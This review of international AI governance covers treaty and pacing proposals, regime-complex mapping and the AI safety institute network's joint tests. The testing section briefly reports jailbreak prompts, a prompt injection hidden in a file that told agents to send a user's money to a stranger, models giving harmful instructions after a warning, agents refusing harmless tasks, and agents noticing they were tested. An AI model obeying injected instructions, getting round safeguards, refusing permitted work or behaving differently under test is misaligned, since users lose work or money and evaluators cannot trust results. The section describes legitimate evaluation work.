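Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from the IAEA, which learned to use tips from national intelligence services after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The agency let only a few staff members see the material, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and let states brief the director general privately. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed, though other states would have less reason to accept it. Trager and colleagues do not expect these measures to solve the problem fully.

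The alternative is a club of allies that trust one another. It could start sooner and share more, but it would be least useful in the relationship where mistrust is most dangerous. Trager and colleagues see room for both, with a minimum standard for everyone and stricter standards among allies.

The permanent members of the Security Council are rivals, but they all want to avoid a global catastrophe, and none wants to be threatened by a small group using a downloaded model. Rules on the theft and release of dangerous models may therefore be the easiest to agree on, because a state can accept them without slowing its own research.

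### Treaties and limits on the pace of progress

Proposals for binding agreements have continued. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, and Maas has examined the prospects for a framework convention on AI, the form of treaty that worked for ozone. A conditional treaty can be easier to sign because a government that doubts the danger gives up little if the burdensome duties begin only after an agreed warning sign, such as a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The signatories would have to decide in advance which test to use and who runs it, because the owner of a model close to the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

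Other proposals would limit the speed of progress. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested, as one option, an agreement backed by a new organization to limit how much capability at the frontier could grow each year. Calls for coordinated pacing returned in July 2026 with a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

It is hard to say what such a limit should measure. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but progress also comes from better methods. A rough measure that combines the two is effective computing power:

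growth in effective computing power = growth in computing power × growth in efficiency

If an agreement let effective computing power grow fourfold a year, developers could use a third more computing power in a year when efficiency tripled, but would have to use a third less in a year when it rose sixfold. A simpler agreement that froze the computing power of the largest training runs would still let effective computing power grow three- to sixfold a year. To limit progress itself, inspectors would need to know about training methods, the information companies and governments least want to show them.

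Because there are so few frontier developers, a few companies and two or three governments could in principle conclude a pacing agreement. But it would soon need more members. Suppose the developers outside it are six months behind, and the members agree to advance at half their normal speed. If the outsiders keep up their usual pace, they catch up after a year. The members then have to bring them in, abandon the limit or stop selling them chips.

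## Mapping the AI regime complex and proposals to strengthen it

Other researchers tried to describe existing institutions rather than design new ones for frontier AI. In a 2023 research agenda, Tallberg and colleagues separated this empirical work from judgments about whether the institutions are democratic and fair. They suggested classifying AI rules by whether they cover many uses of AI or only one, whether a central institution supports them, whether they are binding, whether they come from public or private bodies, and whether they concern military uses.

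### Who leads

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reviews several early maps. One of them, Lewin Schmitt's from 2021, sorts the main international initiatives by who led them and whether they used an existing institution or created a new one.

| | Existing institution | New one |
|---|---|---|
| Led by states | G7, G20, Council of Europe, talks on autonomous weapons | Global Partnership on AI, AI Partnership for Defense (the United States and allied militaries) |
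| Led by others | UN, European Commission, OECD, standards bodies | Partnership on AI (founded by large American technology companies) |

International organizations count as "others" when they developed their AI policies with considerable independence from their members.

Eight of the eleven entries used existing institutions. Governments may prefer arrangements they know, but Schmitt acknowledged that there might also have been failed attempts to create more new bodies, which would not appear in the table.

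Schmitt saw a fragmented regime starting to gather around the OECD. Seven countries outside the OECD had signed its AI principles, and both the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI had built on them. The OECD became central in practice because it had experts, data and an early text that others could borrow, though it had no authority over them. Cities hardly featured in the regime, although they matter in climate governance and in the idea of polycentric governance.

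### More than a hundred institutions

Later work counted many more institutions. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, with data from 2015 to 2024, describes a complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, which roughly mean how many institutions it has, how much they differ, how closely they connect and whether any stands above the others. In *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, call that study the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex and report that it found a field with no hierarchy, concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function.

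The lack of hierarchy is unsurprising, but the weak differentiation is a problem for people who defend regime complexes as a division of labor. If a hundred institutions do similar things, much of their work may be duplication. But they could also be dividing the work by region. For example, the OECD and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, both publish guidance on AI, but for largely different governments.

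The concentration in Europe may partly reflect the method, because a simple count gives a small European committee the same weight as a forum that represents much of a continent. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) highlights regional forums that together represent 62 percent of the world economy and favor practical, flexible approaches to AI safety.

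It is also hard to tell whether a hundred institutions is a lot. There are several times as many environmental treaties, but counts of treaties and institutions are not directly comparable. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) compares AI with other transnational issues.

The number of institutions is a poor guide to how many countries they reach. According to Natorski, only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important collaborations, which leaves many parts of the world with little AI governance. Guey and colleagues point out that the 2025 data stop before the newest bodies appeared, and that they describe how institutions relate to one another but not what they value. They try to fill both gaps by coding fifteen institutions themselves.

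### Stacks, anchors and hooks

The newest maps are meant for people who have to find their way through the rules. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report on a discussion held that April by the Forum for Cooperation on AI. The participants considered a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, which proposes three tools:

- *The stack* arranges policy instruments in layers, according to how abstract they are. It grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.
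- *The map* plots the same instruments by subject, such as transparency, safety or accountability.
- *Anchors and hooks* describe how instruments depend on one another. An anchor provides a foundation, and a hook builds on it.

One instrument can be both an anchor and a hook. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies can report how they manage the risks of advanced AI. This reporting framework is an anchor for other instruments on risk management, and becomes a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. A company could then presumably use some of the same information for the framework and the Act.

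Participants warned of "anchor inflation", since calling too many instruments foundational would make the label useless. They also wanted the tools to track changes in what institutions do, since a safety institute could begin by watching for new risks and later enforce rules. Their most common request was to keep the tools up to date, because the field can change within a week.

The growth from eight layers to 15 suggests that governments and companies now use more kinds of instruments, but the count also depends on how the report divides the layers. The mapping follows recommendations in an earlier Brookings paper that argued for distributed governance, and three of that paper's four authors helped write the summary of the discussion. The tools are supposed to make a distributed system easier to use, but they do not test whether it works better than a centralized one.

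### Conflict, coordination and gaps

With these maps, observers can partly answer the questions Cihon and colleagues wanted them to ask about conflict, coordination and gap-filling.

None of the maps documents an open conflict between international AI rules like the one between TRIPS and the biodiversity convention. One reason is that most of the rules are too vague to conflict. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness, a principle that every G20 member supports. The international texts therefore appear to agree, but countries apply the principle differently. According to the paper, it led the EU to ban facial recognition, while China, citing social stability, permits software that recognizes people's ethnicity. The EU's final law is less strict than this suggests, since police may still use biometric identification for a narrow list of crimes.

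The differences become a burden when governments turn principles into law. Participants in the 2026 discussion said that requirements vary in terms, definitions and scope. Some argued that this hurts small organizations and public bodies most, because they spend effort reconciling rules instead of improving their practices. One speaker thought part of the divergence was only apparent, since governments may be moving in the same direction at different speeds. A map made at a single date cannot distinguish this difference in timing from a lasting disagreement.

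There is more evidence of coordination, for example in the G7's Hiroshima process, which drew on work by the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. But these groups have many members in common, and Roberts and colleagues still describe most work on AI governance as siloed. They do not always see this as a problem, since diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have little reason to coordinate with engineers who write risk management standards for businesses. They do think that separate efforts to write authoritative AI principles have done harm.

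Rivals coordinate much less. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI proposed by the United States and another proposed by China, both without a vote. Each country supported the other's resolution. According to Brookings, their direct cooperation on AI was still tentative, and was most concrete on avoiding an unintended conflict caused by autonomous weapons.

Institutions have also filled some gaps. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. Military AI other than autonomous weapons had received little attention until the Netherlands hosted an international meeting on it in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

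States can adopt a text on AI without carrying it out. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the tools for putting it into practice. The recommendation is not binding, so the others faced no consequences. The Council of Europe's AI treaty binds the states that ratify it, but Roberts and colleagues note that states have usually been slow to ratify the council's treaties. Some countries that had no part in drafting earlier council treaties refused to join them and pressed for a UN process instead.

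Neither Schmitt's table nor the fifteen institutions coded in 2026 include a body dedicated to AI-enabled cyberwarfare, one of the gaps that worried Cihon and colleagues in 2020. Both lists are incomplete, so such a body could exist. Much of the rivalry over powerful AI also takes place outside international institutions. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that commercial AI has a regime complex but argues that the strategic race to build artificial general intelligence does not, because governments in that race rely on measures such as export controls on chips and campaigns for self-sufficiency. A list of institutions omits these measures, although they may affect frontier AI more than most of the listed bodies do.

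These maps all record texts, members and links, not whether AI systems became safer or treated people more fairly. A citation shows that one organization's staff have read another's work, but they might have written the same rules anyway. The maps also miss some legal changes. Tallberg and colleagues point out that governments can reinterpret existing law, for instance by applying the rule of proportionality in war to autonomous weapons, without creating anything a researcher could count.

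AI also keeps changing, which according to LawAI is a central concern of Maas's book. An institution can therefore become inadequate even if its mandate and its links to other institutions stay the same.

### Strengthening a weak complex

Roberts and colleagues want governments to improve existing institutions. They describe two sets of barriers to anything more ambitious. One set is geopolitical and comes from the lack of a world government, which leaves states unsure whether others will keep their promises. This uncertainty is worse for AI because states expect the technology to bring economic and military advantages. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

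The institutional barriers come partly from past success. Since 1945, states have founded many organizations, and decolonization has brought many more countries into them. The problems have also become more complex, but old organizations have been slow to adapt, and new ones have added overlapping mandates.

Roberts and colleagues therefore propose coordinating existing institutions better and giving each more capacity. They expect improvements in one institution to support improvements in others. For instance, the OECD might settle a definition, a standards body could turn it into a test, and regulators in several countries could then require that test. None of this would need a new treaty, and each step would be useful even if the next one failed.

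They attribute part of the institutional barriers to having too many organizations. This could also count against the plan, which adds no new organizations but keeps all the existing ones. The geopolitical barriers would also remain. Closer work between the OECD and UNESCO is realistic because it does not depend on a bargain between the United States and China, but for the same reason it may do little about the risks that only such a bargain could reduce.

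In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick also treat many institutions as the likely outcome, and ask how governments can make such a system work as well as possible. They think a regime complex for AI should build scientific understanding, set norms and standards, share the benefits of AI, and protect collective security. Several institutions could work on all four at once. Governments could choose different members for each task, including every country in some and only a few capable or like-minded countries in others. They could also begin with non-binding agreements where a treaty isn't feasible.

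Klein and Patrick acknowledge that with no institution in charge, or even a "high-level conductor", efforts can overlap and leave gaps, and governments can be hard to hold to account. A dissatisfied country can also turn to a more favourable forum or found a rival one. They propose negotiating shared principles early and including rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI safety summit in 2023.

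Their argument assumes that different institutions will take on different tasks. Data from Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this had not happened much by the end of the period the data cover. Institutions might specialize later, but each has its own members and budget, and no one can order it to leave a popular subject to another institution.

### The internet as a model

In the Brookings paper of February 2025, Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff go further and argue that attempts to consolidate AI governance are premature. They prefer a distributed "network of networks" like the internet, where information can take the fastest of many routes and get around a failure. They think AI governance with many forums would be similarly resilient and could work on several problems in parallel. They also argue that no single government or body has the capacity to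 do everything.

The comparison works best for sharing information. If a testing institute finds a flaw in a model, it can warn regulators through several channels, and it does not matter which warning arrives first. The comparison works less well for making rules, because forums are not interchangeable. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also took the subject to the General Assembly, which acted on it, but the Assembly's resolutions are not legally binding as a treaty would be.

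Computers on the internet also follow common protocols, so a network in Brazil can pass data to one in Japan without a separate agreement. AI governance has nothing as widely shared. The participants in the 2026 discussion considered the OECD's principles and its definition of AI among the closest things to a universal reference point. One participant wanted to reserve "interoperability" for technical systems that exchange information, because applying the term to laws might make a political choice look like a technical necessity. For laws, this participant thought the goal should be compatibility, meaning that different rules can exist side by side.

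Kerry and colleagues also appeal to Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of connection points. A hundred institutions can form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. But if each institution has a working relationship with five others, only 250 of those pairs, or about 5 percent, are connected, and the rest do little to spread information.

Some parts of the internet are centralized. A nonprofit called ICANN manages the system of domain names and numbers, because two websites cannot use the same address. An American government agency appointed its first board, and ICANN later became accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet", an arrangement Kerry helped to work out. The internet thus combines many independent networks with one body for a task that requires a single answer. AI governance could be organized in the same way, perhaps with one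 international contact point for emergencies, but this example supports a small central body as much as it supports a network.

Kerry and colleagues hold up the cooperation of internet engineers as a model, but they acknowledge that AI raises much broader policy questions than domain names do. They add that the internet has spread harmful information and that engineers had to improve its security and privacy afterwards. Like Kerry and colleagues, Klein and Patrick favor several institutions, but they draw a less hopeful lesson from cyberspace. They call it a "cautionary tale" in which discord among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation.

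### Is duplication an experiment?

Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts will duplicate others. They see this duplication as a source of natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed, some merely survive and some fail. But to learn from these experiments, someone has to measure the results and work out what caused them. Someone then has to copy what worked and stop what did not.

Nobody is currently responsible for measuring the results. The OECD keeps a database of AI policies in more than 80 countries and a catalogue of standards and evaluation tools, but the database does not show which policies reduced harm. In 2026, participants in the Brookings discussion were still asking for mapping exercises to identify what works. They also wanted common terms for incidents, including terms that distinguish near misses from failures.

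Without common terms, comparisons between countries can mislead. Suppose 100 AI incidents happen in a country whose strict reporting rules catch 60 percent of them, and 150 happen in a similar country whose looser rules catch 30 percent. The statistics would show 60 incidents in the first country and 45 in the second, so an observer might recommend the second country's rules even though more incidents happened there.

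Cause and effect would be hard to establish even with perfect reporting. As with the Brussels effect, a strict rule in one market may make a product safer in a country that has no such rule. That country would then seem to have managed well without regulation.

A government can learn from trials it runs itself, as Singapore did. It set up a sandbox, a program that matches companies with outside testers who check the companies' AI systems for particular problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong, so Singapore added a scheme to accredit testers. It could do this because the same government ran the trial, saw the response and had the authority to expand it. But strong demand doesn't prove that the tested systems became safer.

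A failed international effort is harder to stop than a failed firm. A firm that loses its customers runs out of money, but an international body can continue for as long as its members pay for it, even if few people use its work. The Partnership on AI continued after the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020 because it concluded that the partnership had not changed the attitudes of its member companies.

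The Global Partnership on AI is a more encouraging case. Roberts and colleagues found in early 2024 that it had made little progress toward agreement on meaningful initiatives, and it merged with the OECD's work later that year. But it was unusually easy to absorb because the OECD already hosted it. Merging two organizations with different members, staffs and legal foundations would require governments to agree on who gives up what.

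### The reply from supporters of a center

Some writers still want a central organization for the most serious risks. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, proposes one led by the European Union to guard against catastrophes from artificial general intelligence, autonomous AI or the misuse of frontier systems. Bayer treats AI as a security risk that countries share.

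The emphasis on catastrophe points to the main weakness of governing by experiment, which is that failed experiments become less worthwhile as the technology becomes more dangerous. A country that chooses bad rules for hiring software can repair some of the harm and adopt better ones. But where harm spreads from the most permissive country, a failure can hurt everyone before anyone has learned from it.

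Supporters of a center can also accept most of the case for many bodies and still argue that those bodies need central services, such as maintaining shared definitions and comparing results. Klein and Patrick's missing conductor would do some of this work. Whoever led the coordination that Roberts and colleagues recommend would also do some of it, since a hundred institutions are unlikely to coordinate on their own.

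Bayer's choice of leader is harder to defend. The EU has experience in regulation, and its large market gives it some influence over companies abroad. But the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate that total investment in AI is $763 billion in the United States and $97 billion in China, compared with $46 billion in France and Germany combined. Bayer's organization would need the consent of governments that have so far preferred other approaches to regulation. The same barrier led Roberts and colleagues to make a more modest proposal.

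A smaller center that only measured and compared the institutions' results would require less of them. The OECD already has much of the data, although it would have to assess its own programs and many countries are not members. The center could publish its findings and leave each institution's members to decide whether to merge or close it. The institutions would still have to hand over evidence about their own results, and failing ones would have the most reason to refuse.

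## The network of AI safety institutes

Governments already run a distributed arrangement for working out how to test advanced AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, connects public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its members created it without a treaty, and it cannot bind them. It offers a way to check the 2020 arguments against an existing institution, although its subject is much narrower than the one Cihon and colleagues had in mind.

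### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The first institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 28 governments and the EU signed a declaration there. The British and American governments also announced AI safety institutes. According to TIME, they wanted the technical capacity to judge for themselves how safe the most advanced models were. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024.

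The institutes first worked in pairs. The American institute signed a memorandum with the British one and agreed to develop testing tools with the EU's AI Office, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Ten institutes would need 45 such agreements to connect every pair, so a joint arrangement was simpler.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, commits them to very little. It lists steps they "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together.

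The Network opened in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not become members, though the EU represents them indirectly. Kenya joined without having signed it. China was absent even though it had attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out.

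The U.S. Department of Commerce hoped that the Network, which links ten separate institutes, would help "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how separate institutes could do this. Countries would measure safety in the same way, but each could still decide how much of it to require. For example, they might all use one test of how well a model helps hackers, scored from 0 to 100. One country might ban models that score above 40 and another only those above 70, but the developer would need to run the test only once.

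### Ten unequal members

The Seoul statement contains no rules on leadership or voting. CSIS concluded that, by default, members would decide by consensus or opt in to projects individually. The United States was the network's first chair, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator in December 2025.

The members' institutes have different powers and resources. In late 2024 most of the established ones had budgets of around $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff, while the British institute had about $65 million. Some belonged to government departments or standards agencies, and Singapore's belonged to a university. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would found institutes, though both have since done so. Only the EU's member, the AI Office, is also a regulator. Its power to investigate breaches of EU law comes from the AI Act and does not depend on the Network.

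The institutes also differ in which models they can examine. The director of the American institute said in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had agreed to work with it on tests. Those agreements were with the American institute alone, and CSIS warned that the law might prevent members of the network from sharing sensitive information about models. An institute that found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model might therefore be unable to tell the other nine.

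The Network seems to have little money of its own. At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as fake images, but much of the government money was for national programs. South Korea, for example, planned to spend $1.8 million a year through its own institute.

### The joint tests

Members have published three joint testing exercises, which they ran more to learn how to test models across languages and countries than to score the models.

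| | Pilot, November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for cybersecurity |
| Tasks | Academic knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages | About 700 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 agent tasks per language, and 119 hacking challenges |
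| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Main finding | Small differences in method can change the result | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Agents often failed, and AI graders often disagreed with people |

The February exercise had cybersecurity and language strands. For the language strand, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts through both models and had another AI model grade the answers. Speakers of each language then checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get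 around a model's safeguards. In some languages, the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

The July exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group carried an unstated risk, such as a request to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

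*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, either by refusing a harmless request or, in the tasks with an unmarked risk, by being unable to work the tools. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30 percent in English. A more capable agent could therefore score higher without being more cautious.

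The larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33 to 57 percent across languages. Part of this range could be chance, since each result came from a single run of 156 tasks. Treating the tasks as a random sample, the margin of error around 46 percent is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Differences of less than about 11 points between two languages could plausibly be due to chance. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages differ by more than that, but many in between do not. Faulty translations added to the uncertainty, because a tool sometimes stopped working when translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code.

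The two AI graders could not reliably replace human graders. One disagreed with them in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Both usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless.

For cybersecurity, the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same hacking challenges while changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Allowing an agent to process twice as much text hardly helped, and repeating each challenge ten times instead of five barely reduced the uncertainty. For 119 challenges, stopping at five repetitions saves 595 runs per model and setting, which matters to an institute with a small budget.

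### Why "safety" left the name

In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the Network's directors met in Vancouver that July, they discussed renaming the Network too. Some members opposed the proposal and it failed, according to the head of the South Korean institute, whom Yoo (2025) interviewed for *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*.

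The members adopted the present name in San Diego that December. The UK government attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* that the head of the Korean institute gave a similar reason, but also confirmed that the change followed calls led by the UK. It is unclear what changed the opponents' minds. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia have kept "safety" in their own names.

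The American center has been direct about what it wants. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that its participation is meant to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promises to keep advocating for US interests. (NIST is the US standards agency to which the center belongs.)

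The new name suits the Network better than the old one in some ways, because even the early exercises were mainly about measurement methods. But the members' priorities seem to have changed. At the launch in 2024, they issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026, they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Their reason was that some tests do not measure risk at all. By July, their stated aim was to support "trusted adoption" of AI.

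### What the members agreed in 2026

The February list appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, along with eight points of agreement. Under these points, evaluators should know why they are running a test, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, and check their results for errors. They should decide whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use, describe each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, make the main findings understandable to nonspecialists, and consider other languages and cultures.

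Few researchers would object to any of this. But besides risk models, the members and the companies they met could not settle what to measure first when money is short, how much to publish about tests of dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

The Network published its first guidance document in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is written for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that a computer can grade, and sets out roughly this procedure:

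1. Decide what the test is for, and define the ability it should measure.
2. Choose an existing test that measures this ability. It should not be so easy that all the best models get similar scores, and the models should not have seen the answers in training.
3. Divide the questions into three separate sets: a few for trying things out, most for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the rest for the final score.
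4. Grade every model by the same criteria. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
5. If an AI model does the grading, compare a sample of its grades with those of people.
6. Start with a small run, repeat each question several times, and keep full records, including the model's version, its provider and all the settings.
7. Read the transcripts for bugs, cheating and signs that the model has noticed it is taking a test. Report the uncertainty.

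The third step prevents a common mistake. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions has partly selected for luck, and the model will probably do worse on new ones. But dividing the questions leaves fewer for the final score. The document suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent for it, which might be 25 questions from a test of 100, and a score of 50 percent on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 20 points. The advice works much better for large tests, and a footnote acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentages.

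Several of these steps address problems the members had met in their own exercises, such as tests run only once, unreliable AI graders and agents that realized they were in a simulation, which suggests that the members learned from working together. However, the guidance excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. It also leaves out how to interpret the results, although common approaches to interpreting tests were one of the Network's four priorities in 2024.

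Some members have since published their own answers to the open questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible except details that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start with the decision the test should inform. Future guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

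### Fast to found, slower to produce

The Network's history supports the argument that decentralized bodies can start quickly. It opened a year after the Bletchley summit, while the IAEA took 44 months from proposal to opening. The members also changed its name and its lead without having to ratify anything.

The Network's output has been slower. Its first guidance appeared 20 months after the launch and covers only part of the subject. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it grew about 32-fold in that time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) had found no published joint exercise by November 2026 after the one in July 2025. A central organization with its own staff might have moved faster once it existed, because the Network depends on institutes that also work for their own governments.

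The same informality makes it easy for a member to do less. The United States attended the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but did not take part in the testing exercise whose results the members published for the meeting. The other members went ahead, using a version of one hacking test that the American center had made available. A central body that relied on American money might have found it harder to continue.

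### Taking part and being in charge

Cihon and colleagues feared that poor countries could not afford to take part in many separate forums. The Network keeps some of the costs down. Its members have met alongside large machine learning conferences in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, which many of their researchers would want to attend anyway. They also share translations and software that each would otherwise produce alone.

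A member can take part in a test without being able to run one. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The leads always ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya began by grading and analyzing answers in Kiswahili, and in the agent exercise it added ten new fraud tasks, including ones on phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. According to the public record, Kenya's institute has a permanent team but no dedicated computing power.

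There is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either, so poverty is not the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run them. Still, the arrangement has a practical weakness, because the AI graders were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili and the people best able to notice this had little control over how the graders worked.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. The Network could do this without becoming more centralized. A central laboratory would not automatically solve the problem, since it could also run all the tests itself and ask Kenya only for translations. Kenya would gain more if the laboratory's rules gave members a say in which dangers to test for.

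### Coordination among friends

The Network has coordinated better than much of the wider AI regime complex. Its members agreed on common tasks and then deliberately varied how they ran them. Australia and Japan repeated part of the February exercise on different systems to see whether the results changed. In the agent exercise, France tried a different prompt for the AI grader, and South Korea tested models of different sizes. Members could compare the results because they used largely the same tasks, which is rarely possible when separate institutions try different policies.

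The ten institutes can also catch one another's mistakes, but only if they test separately. The joint exercises allowed limited cross-checking because Singapore ran most of the language tests, and a mistake in its setup could have affected every language.

The Network has mostly coordinated on subjects where its members had little to lose. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, November 2024) suggested that it seek agreement on safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. This could have produced expectations that companies disliked. For their first guidance, the members chose a less contentious subject, how to run automatically graded tests properly.

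A few governments have had most of the influence. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led all the exercises, and the 2026 guidance builds mainly on a NIST document. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues compared a great power to a dominant buyer that institutions have to accommodate. The Network's change of name partly fits this description, although other members blocked it for a few months. CSIS, whose paper had financial support from Microsoft, wanted members' influence to match their contributions, which would favor the Americans and the British. This would reward governments for investing more but make the Network more vulnerable if one of them lost interest.

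China's absence is the most serious limit on what the Network can coordinate. The Seoul statement described a network "among key partners", and most members are American allies. This probably made agreement easier, but it also means the United States and China could each test a model by their own methods and disagree about whether it is dangerous, with no common procedure for determining who is right. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone may download, but they need the developer's cooperation to test unreleased ones. CSIS thought the Network should be open to more countries able to contribute. China clearly has the expertise, but NIST's aim of countering authoritarian influence makes an invitation unlikely.

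### Tests without enforcement

The Network does not license models, inspect data centers or punish anyone. If several institutes found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they could warn the developer and their own governments, within the limits of their agreements. If the developer released the model anyway, the Network could do nothing. The EU's AI Office might act under EU law, and other governments might have laws of their own, but the response would differ from country to country.

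The network's founders described it as a forum for technical expertise and left policy to each government, so it was never a substitute for the regulators that Erdélyi and Goldsmith or Trager and colleagues proposed. Of the functions that Ho and colleagues listed, it does some safety research and preliminary work on standards, but it does not monitor compliance or control chips.

The Network's methods could still become binding if a regulator adopted them. CSIS thought the AI Office might draw on the Network's work when writing the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. The code calls for valid, reproducible evaluations, and the Network's guidance gives evaluators practical advice on both requirements. A future international body could use the guidance in the same way, since it would need agreed tests before it could certify anyone. It would also need to know how to test agents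 and safeguards, and which results should stop a release. The 2026 guidance covers none of these, and governments would find it hardest to agree on which results should stop a release.

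## The UN panel and dialogue and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The Network's ten members do not include China or most developing countries. Two newer arrangements, like the early proposals for a central body, are meant for every state. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments, and China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Neither arrangement has produced a binding rule yet.

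### An agency, but not yet

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members, about 40 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, published an interim report that December under the title *Governing AI for Humanity*. Like the scholars who wrote that year's taxonomies, they started with functions and left the choice of institutions for later. They listed seven, roughly in order of how much authority each requires:

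1. assess where AI is heading and what its effects might be
2. make national rules work together and ground them in international law
3. harmonize standards and methods of managing risk
4. help countries use AI for economic and social benefit
5. share talent, computing power and data
6. monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies
7. develop norms and hold states accountable for following them

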